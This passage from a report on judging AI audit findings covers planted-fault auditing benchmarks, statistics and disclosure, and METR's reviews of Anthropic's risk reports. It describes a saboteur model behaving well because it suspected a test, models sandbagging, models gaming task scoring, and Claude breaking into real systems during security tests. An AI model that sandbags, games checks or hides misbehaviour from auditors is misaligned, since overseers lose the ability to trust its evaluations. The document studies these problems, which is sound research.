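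Larger tests so far have replaced the human auditors with AI. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, 58.0% with the best additional tool, and 22.3% with the worst. The rate fell partly because some tools produced misleading results, which the investigator followed instead of exploring on its own.

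These rates are more precise than those from human tests, but the standard for success was looser than it would be for a verifier's finding. The investigator could make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The investigator also started from the premise that there was something to find. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so this benchmark cannot provide a false-alarm rate.

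### False alarms and the lesson of ape language

The Institute's auditors considered Yew 95% likely to be sandbagging. It was a copy of a small model that the auditors already had and knew to be harmless, and the organisers had only padded it to look larger. The auditors expected a bigger model to perform better, so they read its ordinary mistakes as signs of deceit. An automated tool made a similar error about Baobab, suggesting that a score close to 50% might be a deliberate attempt to avoid suspicion.

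Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the same institute had warned about such errors earlier in 2025, in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes, attributed human traits to the animals too readily and lacked a clear theory of what would count as language. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in evaluations that present a few alarming transcripts as evidence of a model's intentions.

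Defenders of these evaluations can reply that one clear transcript establishes that a model is capable of a dangerous act, whatever we call its motives. Engineers don't wait for a failure rate before they investigate a crack in a wing. This is a good reason to investigate an alarm. But a committee can't tell from one transcript how likely the alarm is to be true, because that depends on how often the same method would produce equally alarming transcripts from a harmless model.

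Blind tests can measure how often a verifier raises false alarms if they include harmless models, as the tests by Taylor and Treutlein and their colleagues did. The result may depend on small details. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an AI auditor that read models' answers to questions meant to draw out a confession, including answers from a model without a planted fault. The auditor's false-alarm rate depended on the prompt the models had received. Its typical mistake was to report a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model.

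### Experts' predictions and measured results

When nobody can plant an answer, researchers can ask experts to predict the result of an experiment. In 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, while economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. After finishing, the programmers still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%.

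This was one experiment, so we can't infer from it how often such experts are wrong in general. But it shows that experts from different fields can make the same error, and that people can misjudge the direction of an effect they have just experienced. A verifier who has spent three weeks with a model may be similarly sure of a wrong impression.

METR's 2026 follow-up illustrates how quickly a measurement can become outdated as AI tools change. Among programmers who had returned from the first study, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more). For new participants the estimate was 4% less. METR considered these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made them less willing to take part and led them to hold back tasks they might have had to do without it.

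### Why a measured rate may not carry over

A verifier's score on planted faults is useful to a committee only if real faults are about as hard to find. Researchers disagree about which are harder. *AuditBench* acknowledges that planted faults may be easier to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces inside it that a fault arising gradually in ordinary training might not. Planted faults may also be harder to find, because they can be trained in without the model having to reason about them. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to plan it in writing. A model that decided to underperform by reasoning about it might reveal the plan to anyone who read that reasoning.

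Measured accuracy also depends heavily on how researchers plant a fault. In *AuditBench*, researchers trained some models on documents describing a behaviour and others on examples of it, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train them not to confess. Across all tools, Sheshadri and colleagues report an average success rate of 51.3% for the easiest combination and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which combination most resembles a real fault. If a verifier's detection rate lay in this range and its false-alarm rate was 5%, a clean report would reduce a 10% chance of a fault to between 5.4% and 8.3%.

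Even a copy of the same fault can give different results. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the March 2025 test on a different base model. One useful technique on the original was to ask the model to continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. This revealed information about the hidden objective in 11.4% of attempts, but on the copy the rate was close to zero.

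Verifiers change too, so a rate for an investigator that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 does not describe one that runs on a newer model. A human team's rate depends on its tools and how much time it has. The fingerprint review *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* makes a similar point about eyewitnesses, whose reliability depends on how the police collect and interpret their memories. Some tests also give auditors help that they would not get in practice. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), the auditors looking for the misbehaving model had hints about the circumstances in which it misbehaved.

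Evaluation awareness is the most serious obstacle, because it can hide a fault during the audit. One of Anthropic's saboteurs was ordered to release another AI model without authorisation. In its private reasoning, it considered that this might be a test and that refusing could earn it more freedom for sabotage later, and then it refused. A verifier who saw only the refusal would have thought the model was behaving well. The auditor also found open sabotage by this model in other transcripts, but might find none from a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test.

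Suppose a verifier catches 75% of planted faults, but 40% of models with a real fault recognise the audit and behave well during it. The verifier's true detection rate is then 0.6 × 75% = 45%. With a 10% prior probability of a fault and a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of a fault after a clean report is 6.0%, but a committee using the measured rate would put it at 2.8%. More tests on models that cannot recognise an audit would make the 75% estimate more precise without correcting this error. Treutlein and colleagues therefore want future tests to include saboteurs that notice when they are being evaluated.

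### What would settle the question

Part of the problem is only a shortage of tests. If a verifier makes no mistakes at all, the number of models needed to support a claim with 95% confidence is:

| Claim about the verifier | Models needed |
|---|---|
| **Catches at least 75% of faults** | 11 faulty models |
| **Catches at least 90% of faults** | 29 faulty models |
| **Raises a false alarm on at most 5% of sound models** | 59 sound models |

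If the verifier missed one faulty model, the test would need 46 faulty models instead of 29. An automated auditor can examine that many models quickly. A human team that spends three weeks on each model would need about five years to examine even 29 faulty and 59 sound ones, and by then its methods would be out of date. Several teams could share the work, but this would measure their average accuracy rather than any one team's. Committees can therefore expect good measurements of automated auditors and short human audits, but only rough measurements of the long audits they rely on most.

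Verifiers would also have to take these tests without knowing it. Forensic laboratories with blind quality-control programmes slip prepared evidence into an examiner's normal cases so that the examiner takes no special care. A developer could do the same by occasionally giving an outside team a model with a planted fault in place of the real one. An independent body should prepare the models and keep the scores, since a developer could otherwise choose easy faults to make its verifiers look reliable.

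It is harder to measure whether success on planted faults predicts success on real ones. Developers sometimes discover a fault that arose by accident in training, and they keep earlier copies of their models. They could give these copies to verifiers who had not heard of the discovery. A committee would have good reason to use the measured rates if verifiers caught such faults about as often as planted ones, and to discount the rates if verifiers caught far fewer. This test would still leave out the faults that nobody has discovered, which are probably the hardest to find, so even the best measurement of the detection rate is likely to be too high.

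## What a report should disclose and whether readers use it

To apply a detection rate measured in a blind test to a report, a committee must know how the work behind the report differed from the test. It depends on the verifier to disclose those differences, and the disclosure helps only if it changes how confident members are in the finding.

Government evaluators have begun to agree on what a report should contain. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, published its points of agreement in the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that evaluators should fix their objective before they start, explain their methods and uncertainties, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They had not agreed on what evaluators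 should withhold or how flexible a report template should be.

More detailed advice followed when the network met in Seoul, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute gives a general list for all kinds of evaluation. The network's own *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) gives step-by-step instructions for automated tests.

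ISED proposes that every report state at least the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the system tested, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. A committee also needs to know what access the verifier had and what was removed from the report.

### What the verifier asked and which system answered

A finding helps a committee make a decision only if the verifier investigated a question the committee has to answer. One test may represent ordinary customers, while another represents people who want to misuse the model. Suppose safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests. Someone who tries once has a 1% chance of getting through, but someone who tries 200 independent rewordings has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. A committee that doesn't know which kind of user the test represented cannot use the 99% figure.

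The committee also needs to know what kind of claim the test can support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates tests of the most a model can do, tests of how well safeguards hold, and comparisons between models. A comparison may give every model the same tools, which can understate what a model could do with better tools. A committee that treated the resulting score as an upper limit would be too confident that the model lacked a dangerous ability.

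Outside verifiers may also do quite different jobs. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, distinguishes outsiders who rerun or review a developer's tests from outsiders who apply their own methods. Unless the report makes clear which job the verifier did, the committee can't tell whether it has two measurements or one measurement and a favourable review of it. The Forum adds that a review of a test's design cannot catch mistakes that arise only when someone runs the test.

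The most demanding version of this item is in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. It gives full credit only if a report states which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the evaluators chose those scores before running the test. In one of its examples, evaluators decide in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skill, while a higher score is only minor evidence for it. An evaluator who sets the threshold after seeing a score of 63% could set it at 65% and report that the model is safe.

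The committee then has to check that the tested system matches the one it is deciding about. It needs to know the exact version tested, which tools the model could use, how much reasoning it could do and whether its safeguards were on. With safeguards on, a low score may mean that the model refused to answer, and someone who bypasses them may be able to get the correct answers.

Test scores also depend on the software around the model and the budget for each attempt. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test of hacking ability in which models performed up to 59% better when the limit on the text they could process rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). Performance was still improving at the higher limit. A committee that saw only the score at 10 million tokens could underestimate what the models can do with a larger budget.

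### How the verifier reached the finding

The same test can give different results depending on how it is run. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its o3 model on questions about faults in virology experiments. The model had to choose one correct answer from several options and scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The test's developer, SecureBio, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who knew only the first result would have concluded that the new model was no better at this task.

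A report should also give readers something to compare a score with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on six biology and chemistry tests with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores. The model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts took a harder version of one test. A committee told that a model matches specialists could decide differently from one told that it outperforms its predecessor.

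The International Network recommends that evaluators record the settings they tried and discarded. Suppose a verifier tries 20 test setups on a sound model, and each has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If the verifier reports only the setup that raised it, the committee will think the alarm is much stronger evidence than it is. A clean report would be misleading in the same way if the verifier had discarded setups that exposed misbehaviour. The network also recommends using one set of questions to adjust a test and another for the final measurement, since a verifier who adjusts the prompts until the model does well on certain questions will overestimate how well it does on others.

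Many evaluators use another AI model to score the answers. A committee then needs to know how often humans checked the scores and how often they disagreed. If a model deceived its user in three transcripts, and the scoring model has a 60% chance of recognising each deception independently of the others, the scoring model will miss all three 6.4% of the time.

The scoring rules can matter more than the number of tests. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. OpenAI recounts that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the task or its scoring. When METR stopped counting these successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3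 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. A committee given only one of these figures would not know that a different scoring rule could make it several times larger or smaller.

A verifier's access limits what it can find. In the blind test by Marks and colleagues, the only team that missed the model's hidden objective was the one that could only chat with the model. A committee that doesn't know whether the verifier could read the model's reasoning or examine its internal workings has no basis for estimating the detection rate.

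Apollo Research's evaluation of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI also describes, shows how access to a model's reasoning can change what a result means. Apollo told the model, in effect, that a high score might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, so there was little sign that it underperformed on purpose. But Apollo could also read its reasoning, and in 52% of these samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment. The rate was zero in the comparison samples without the threat. Apollo could not have reported the model's suspicion if it had seen only the answers.

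Such signs still understate the problem, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to report any test awareness they observe, and warns that a model may be aware even if the transcript shows no sign of it.

### How much a number can support

Every test uses a sample of the questions or situations that a model might meet. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 89%. If *k* is the number of correct answers, *n* the number of questions, *q* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives:

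[*q* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

A committee can learn much less from a smaller test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. A model that got 20 of the 33 right would have a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 75%, which could include both a harmless level of knowledge and a worrying one.

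ISED points out that if a second model scored 87 out of 100, the intervals would overlap and there might be no statistical reason to think it better than the first. This is correct for 100 questions, but overlap alone is not a reliable test. Suppose the two models answered different sets of 1,000 questions and scored 83% and 87%. Their intervals, 80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%, would overlap slightly, yet two equally good models would differ by at least this much only about 1% of the time. When the committee wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, the verifier should report an interval for the difference between their scores.

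A clean record has an interval too. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

Even if a system has no failures in 300 runs, its true failure rate could be close to 1%. At that rate, a company running 100,000 similar tasks a day would have nearly 1,000 failures a day.

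The word "independent" matters a lot here. Suppose the verifier reached 300 runs by running 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model behaved the same way in every repeat of a scenario. The verifier would in effect have only 30 runs, and the true rate could be as high as 9.5%. A report should therefore give the number of different scenarios as well as the total number of runs.

Evaluators often get such uncertainty wrong. NIST, the US standards institute, analysed results from 22 language models on three common tests in its report AI 800-3. It used generalised linear mixed models, which can allow for differences in difficulty between questions. In many cases these models measured the uncertainty more precisely than the usual techniques. A committee doesn't need to follow the method, but it can ask whether an interval applies only to the questions in the test or also to similar questions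 the verifier might have asked.

None of these intervals covers a kind of situation that the verifier never tested.

### What the verifier did not examine

Readers easily mistake an untested area for a safe one. The Frontier Model Forum lists this among the common reasoning errors that reviewers find in developers' safety claims. To avoid it, a committee needs a list of what the verifier left out, such as tasks that last several days, languages other than English or the version of the model the developer's own staff use.

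In an invented example, a verifier catches 80% of the faults that could appear in the situations it tested, but only 70% of all faults would ever appear there, so it catches 56% of all faults. If a committee initially puts the chance of a fault at 10%, and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a clean report lowers that chance to 4.9%. If the committee mistakenly believed the verifier had tested every relevant situation, it would put the chance at 2.3%.

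McCaslin and colleagues also want reports to include how long evaluators had to interpret the results before the developer released the model, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. A committee can use both without technical training. If two members of a team thought a transcript showed deception and four did not, the phrase "the team found no deception" leaves out a disagreement that the committee would want to know about.

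A report should describe any conflict of interest in enough detail to show which result the evaluator has reason to favor. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can judge possible bias and the need for further testing. Suppose a verifier with a 75% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate wants to please the developer and withholds one in five of its alarms, true and false alike. If the prior probability of a fault is 10%, the chance of a fault after a clean report rises from 2.8% to 4.4%, while the chance after an alarm stays at 62.5%. A committee that learns of such a conflict should trust the verifier's clean reports less, but has no reason to trust its alarms less.

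Finally, if a passage has been redacted, the report should say so and state what kind of information the passage contained, who decided to remove it and why. Otherwise the committee can't tell whether it contained a recipe for a pathogen or a criticism of the developer. If the committee can't read the passage, the next-best thing is a statement from an independent person who has.

### What a verifier may withhold

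ISED makes maximum transparency the default. It accepts secrecy for test questions that contain dangerous content or could leak into the training data of later models. It also recommends that verifiers not publish detailed accounts of how they got past a model's safeguards, since others could use the accounts to do the same.

How much to withhold depends on who is reading:

| Reader | What the reader may receive |
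|---|---|
| **The public** | Enough to understand and assess the results, without details that would help people misuse the model |
| **Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight organisations** | More sensitive information, under suitable controls |
| **The developer** | Detailed findings, including weaknesses it needs to fix |

A committee that can stop a release should be in one of the lower two rows. If it receives only the public version, it decides using information that the verifier selected for people who have no decision to make. But ISED's categories don't fully settle what the developer should see. The developer's engineers need to know about a weakness to fix it, and telling them can conflict with keeping some tests secret from them.

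Verifiers can often replace what they remove with something useful, such as a description of how they built and checked a set of questions, or harmless examples of the same type. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a question about modifying a pathogen, in which the pathogen's name and the technical steps are blacked out. The reader can still see that the question asks for a detailed laboratory procedure and ranks in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

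When details are too sensitive to disclose even this way, McCaslin and colleagues let an independent party, such as a government institute, examine the material and provide a statement for the report. A report that does this loses no credit under STREAM. The committee must then trust the independent party, but it can ask what that party saw. A statement such as "We read all 200 questions and consider them a fair test of the stated ability" supports the finding, while "we have reviewed the evaluation" is too vague to do so.

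The Frontier Model Forum takes the opposite default and wants assessors to receive only the information they need, so that developers can protect the model's internal parameters and training data. Both defaults can apply to the same assessment, since one covers what the assessor receives and the other covers what the assessor passes on. But an assessor can't disclose information it never received, so a list of what it did not examine is especially important under the Forum's approach.

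### What the standards cover and how well reports meet them

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the US government's own draft guidance, AI 800-2, which covers choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is mainly for technical staff. The Box Commons, a little-known organisation, asked NIST in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) to acknowledge that people without technical training also use the results. Researchers at Princeton urged NIST to treat a model's reliability as a separate objective alongside its average accuracy. The difference matters to a committee because a model that is right 95% of the time may be wrong unpredictably or always in the same kind of case.

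The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard deals less with individual tests than with the conditions for outside evaluation, such as access, independence and transparency. The other documents differ mainly in the kinds of evaluation they cover:

| Source | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **ISED** | Evaluations in general | Detailed criteria for scoring a report |
| **The International Network** | Automated tests, mostly of what a model can do | How to interpret results, and tests of how a model tends to behave |
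| **NIST's AI 800-2** | Automated benchmark tests | Other kinds of evaluation |
| **McCaslin and colleagues** | Reports on chemical and biological benchmark tests | Whether the tests themselves are any good |
| **OpenAI** | Tests of abilities and safeguards, and comparisons | How to evaluate misaligned behaviour |

The finding "no serious hidden misbehaviour" is a claim about how a model tends to behave. The most detailed of these documents were written for other kinds of claim, so a verifier could follow them closely and still not give a committee the information it needs about hidden faults. Many of their items still apply, such as the version, the number of runs and what the verifier did not examine. A report would mainly need to add the circumstances in which the model might have misbehaved and how many of them the tests reproduced.

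Reports fall short even where detailed criteria exist. Reed and colleagues assessed three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. For most of the tests, two analysts judged each criterion separately, all three researchers settled disagreements, and the companies could object before publication.

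Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, but no single test came close to meeting that many. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Each company disclosed some things the others did not, so each could improve by copying the others.

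None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. The companies did not give example questions, fully describe how they tried to draw out the models' abilities, or say what evidence would have shown their conclusions were wrong. A committee probably needs the last of these most, because a verifier who cannot name a result that would have raised an alarm has not really tested the model.

These results predate STREAM's publication and concern developers' reports on their own models. They show what experienced companies left out without a checklist. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to judge only the reporting, so a high score would not mean that a model was safe. An honest report on a poor test can earn full marks if it gives readers enough information to see that the test is poor.

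### Whether readers use limits and error rates

A committee might ignore all of this information, or it might become suspicious of every verifier who admits a limit. Disclosure improves calibration only if it lowers readers' trust in weak findings more than in strong ones, so an experiment that finds only that trust fell does not show that disclosure helped.

Much of the evidence comes from mock jurors. In *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* (2013), Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell ran two experiments in which laypeople judged a suspect's guilt after an examiner reported a fingerprint match. It made little difference whether the examiner simply stated that the prints matched or claimed to be nearly certain. But people gave the match less weight when the examiner admitted that it could be a mistake, whichever side's lawyer brought out the admission.

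The admission had less effect when the examiner also described the method. This could be reasonable if the description gave people good grounds for confidence, but the technical detail may have reassured them without telling them how often the method fails. A verifier's report usually contains far more about method than about error, so a committee risks reacting the same way.

Mitchell and Garrett studied the subject again in 2019, this time telling laypeople how the examiner had performed on proficiency tests. Laypeople gave less weight to a match from an examiner who had done poorly. In *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Evidence* (2020), Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett gave 1,398 people the transcript of an invented trial in which a forensic examiner provided the main evidence. Participants convicted less often when the examiner had poor results than when no results were mentioned, but excellent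 results did not lead to more convictions.

One explanation is that people assume an expert is excellent until they learn otherwise. If so, experts gain nothing by disclosing a good record and benefit from leaving out a poor one. A committee can correct for this by treating a missing item as a bad sign unless the verifier gives a reason for leaving it out.

In a second study with 1,420 people, Crozier and colleagues had a defence lawyer cross-examine some of the examiners. The cross-examination reduced guilty votes when the examiner had a poor record. A committee could get a similar benefit by having one member question the verifier about the report's limits, since people may overlook a weakness until someone explains why it matters.

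Readers may also judge verifiers by how confident they sound. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues reported two experiments on witnesses who had made an error. The error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about that part of the testimony than if the witness had been unsure. Once the error was known, a less confident witness could seem more credible than a more confident one. People apparently judged witnesses by how well their confidence matched the facts, and a committee should judge verifiers the same way.

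They could do this only because they learned of the error. Sah, Moore and MacCoun examined what happens without such feedback in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013). When information about accuracy was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in paying for an adviser's record when the adviser sounded confident. An AI committee is usually in this position, because a missed fault may not come to light for months, if at all. So it should routinely ask for a verifier's record, especially when the verifier sounds confident.

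Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that stating uncertainty only slightly reduced people's trust in numbers and their source, though some experts worry that it will make people stop listening. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020) reports their five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including one on the BBC News website and a replication with a national sample. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and immigration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw the statement recognised that the figures were less certain. Their trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, and a numerical range had little or no effect.

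This is encouraging for a verifier who wants to write "between 74% and 89%" instead of "83%", but it doesn't show whether readers use the range well. Someone who trusts the source and notices the uncertainty may still decide based on the middle figure alone. For a committee, the important test is whether a range that crosses its release threshold would change its decision.

### Whether disclosing a conflict helps

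The best-known experiment on conflicts of interest produced a worrying result. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked some participants to estimate the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jars more closely, gave them suggestions. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guesses were accurate, while others earned more when the guesses were high. The average amounts were roughly:

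| Adviser's interest | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate guesses** | $16 | $14 |
| **High guesses, not disclosed** | $20 | $17 |
| **High guesses, disclosed** | $24 | $18 |

When the estimators knew about the conflict, they discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But advisers raised their suggestions by about $4 when the conflict was disclosed, so the extra discount was too small, and estimators earned less than they did without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerated more partly to offset the discount they expected, and partly because disclosure made them feel freer to give biased advice.

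The effect could be weaker for verifiers than for these advisers, who were students advising a stranger about coins and had no reputation to protect. Other specialists may read a verifier's report, and a verifier caught exaggerating could lose future work. But the developer is often the verifier's client, so the verifier's reputation may also depend partly on not causing trouble.

Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow it. Rejecting the advice would have suggested that they thought the adviser was dishonest or were unwilling to help. The pressure fell when someone else disclosed the conflict, when people could choose in private, and when they could change their minds later. A committee can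 arrange all three by having its own staff summarise the verifier's interests, discussing the report after the verifier has left, and delaying the final vote by a day.

Some evidence also suggests that disclosure can improve advice. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. More advisers avoided the conflict when they would have to disclose it, and their advice was less biased. So a disclosure rule may do more good by changing which contracts verifiers accept than by changing how committees read their reports. It can't have this effect if every contract in the field involves a similar conflict.

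### What experiments on laypeople can show about a committee

Mock jurors and students differ from a board committee or a regulator. Committee members discuss the report with one another, may have to defend their decision, and often read several reports by the same verifier. Some also know statistics. They may therefore use disclosures better, but they also face a pressure that mock jurors do not, because delaying a release may lose their company money.

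In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the quality of the trial and the stated source of funding. The 269 doctors who responded correctly distinguished good trials from bad ones. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a drug company had paid for the trial as when a government institute had.

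The doctors clearly used the disclosure, but not very precisely. They discounted industry-funded trials about equally, whether the trials were excellent or poor. Some extra doubt is reasonable even about an excellent trial, since a company may choose which trials to publish. But a well-designed trial gives the company less opportunity to influence the result, so a careful reader might have discounted it less.

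The other experiment used real decisions. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and colleagues reported in *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (2019) that a medical journal randomly gave some of its reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest statements. In total, 838 reviewers wrote 3,041 reviews of 1,480 manuscripts. The statements had no detectable effect on reviewers' ratings.

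The two results may differ because of how the readers received the information. The doctors saw the funding source within a short summary, while the reviewers had a separate statement and a full manuscript. A committee reading a long technical report is more like the reviewers. This is a reason to put any conflict of interest, the limits and the error rates next to the finding, although neither experiment tested placement directly. The reviewers may also have thought they could judge the work itself, which a committee without technical skill cannot do.

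The evidence suggests that readers need disclosure to judge well, but gives little reason to think disclosure is enough. Readers respond to a clear admission of error or a poor test record. They respond less predictably to conflicts of interest, and they may take a lack of disclosure as a sign of quality. None of these experiments used AI evaluations, so the size of each effect in a real committee is unknown.

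Researchers could test whether readers use disclosures by giving groups of board members or regulators different versions of the same reports from blind tests, some with error rates, limits and conflicts of interest and some without. Each group would estimate the chance of a fault and decide whether to release the model. If disclosure works, the groups that receive it should reject more of the faulty models without rejecting many more of the sound ones, and their estimates should be more accurate.

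The main difficulty is the number of committees needed. Suppose disclosure led committees to release 30% of faulty models instead of 50%. If each committee judged only one faulty model, researchers would need about 93 committees with disclosure and 93 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. They could use fewer if each committee judged several models, though a committee's decisions would not be fully independent. They could also test individual members first, which would be easier but would miss the effect of discussion.

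## What outside verifiers at AI companies have been able to see

A committee can give a finding full weight only if the verifier saw enough to support it and was free to report it. METR usually discloses what its staff saw at a company, what they left out, and what the company could remove from their report, so readers can judge its work case by case.

### How an outsider's questions corrected Anthropic

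Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is low. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR spent about two months examining the argument, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff read the unredacted report, a critique by another Anthropic team and sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. Anthropic also answered METR's questions in writing and on calls.

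METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment depended on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. Such penalties can teach a model to leave these thoughts out, so people who monitor its reasoning learn less. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR did not have to suspect anyone of lying to uncover this mistake.

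A request for records also led Anthropic to find an error in its own incident count in 2026. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests, and had disclosed three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff later gathered transcripts to share with METR and came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered this before METR had read anything. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

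METR's access in 2025 also had limits. It wanted to ask employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers whether they would answer the same way, but it interviewed only one. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's, but one interview is weak evidence. If one in five knowledgeable employees would have contradicted an answer, one interview had a 20% chance of reaching such a person, and ten would have had an 89% chance. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor.

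METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might reason about unwanted goals without writing anything down. It also thought that blind tests like the one by Marks and colleagues were weak evidence that Anthropic would catch rarer or subtler misbehaviour. METR accepted the conclusion despite these doubts, largely because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage. It had measured the model's abilities itself, so a committee in late 2025 could give the conclusion considerable weight without taking Anthropic's word for everything. The same reasoning would support a much weaker conclusion about a more capable model.

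### Agreement with a conclusion but not with its argument

In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. But it doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of. METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

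That is good evidence for a review written in March, but a committee deciding whether to release the model could not have had it. If METR had done the same work before the release, its finding would have deserved less weight.

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that neither Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that earlier researchers had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

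A single answer can matter in a small survey. If ten people say whether a model could do their job and all say no, the true share who would say yes could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If one had said yes, the upper limit would be 39%.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

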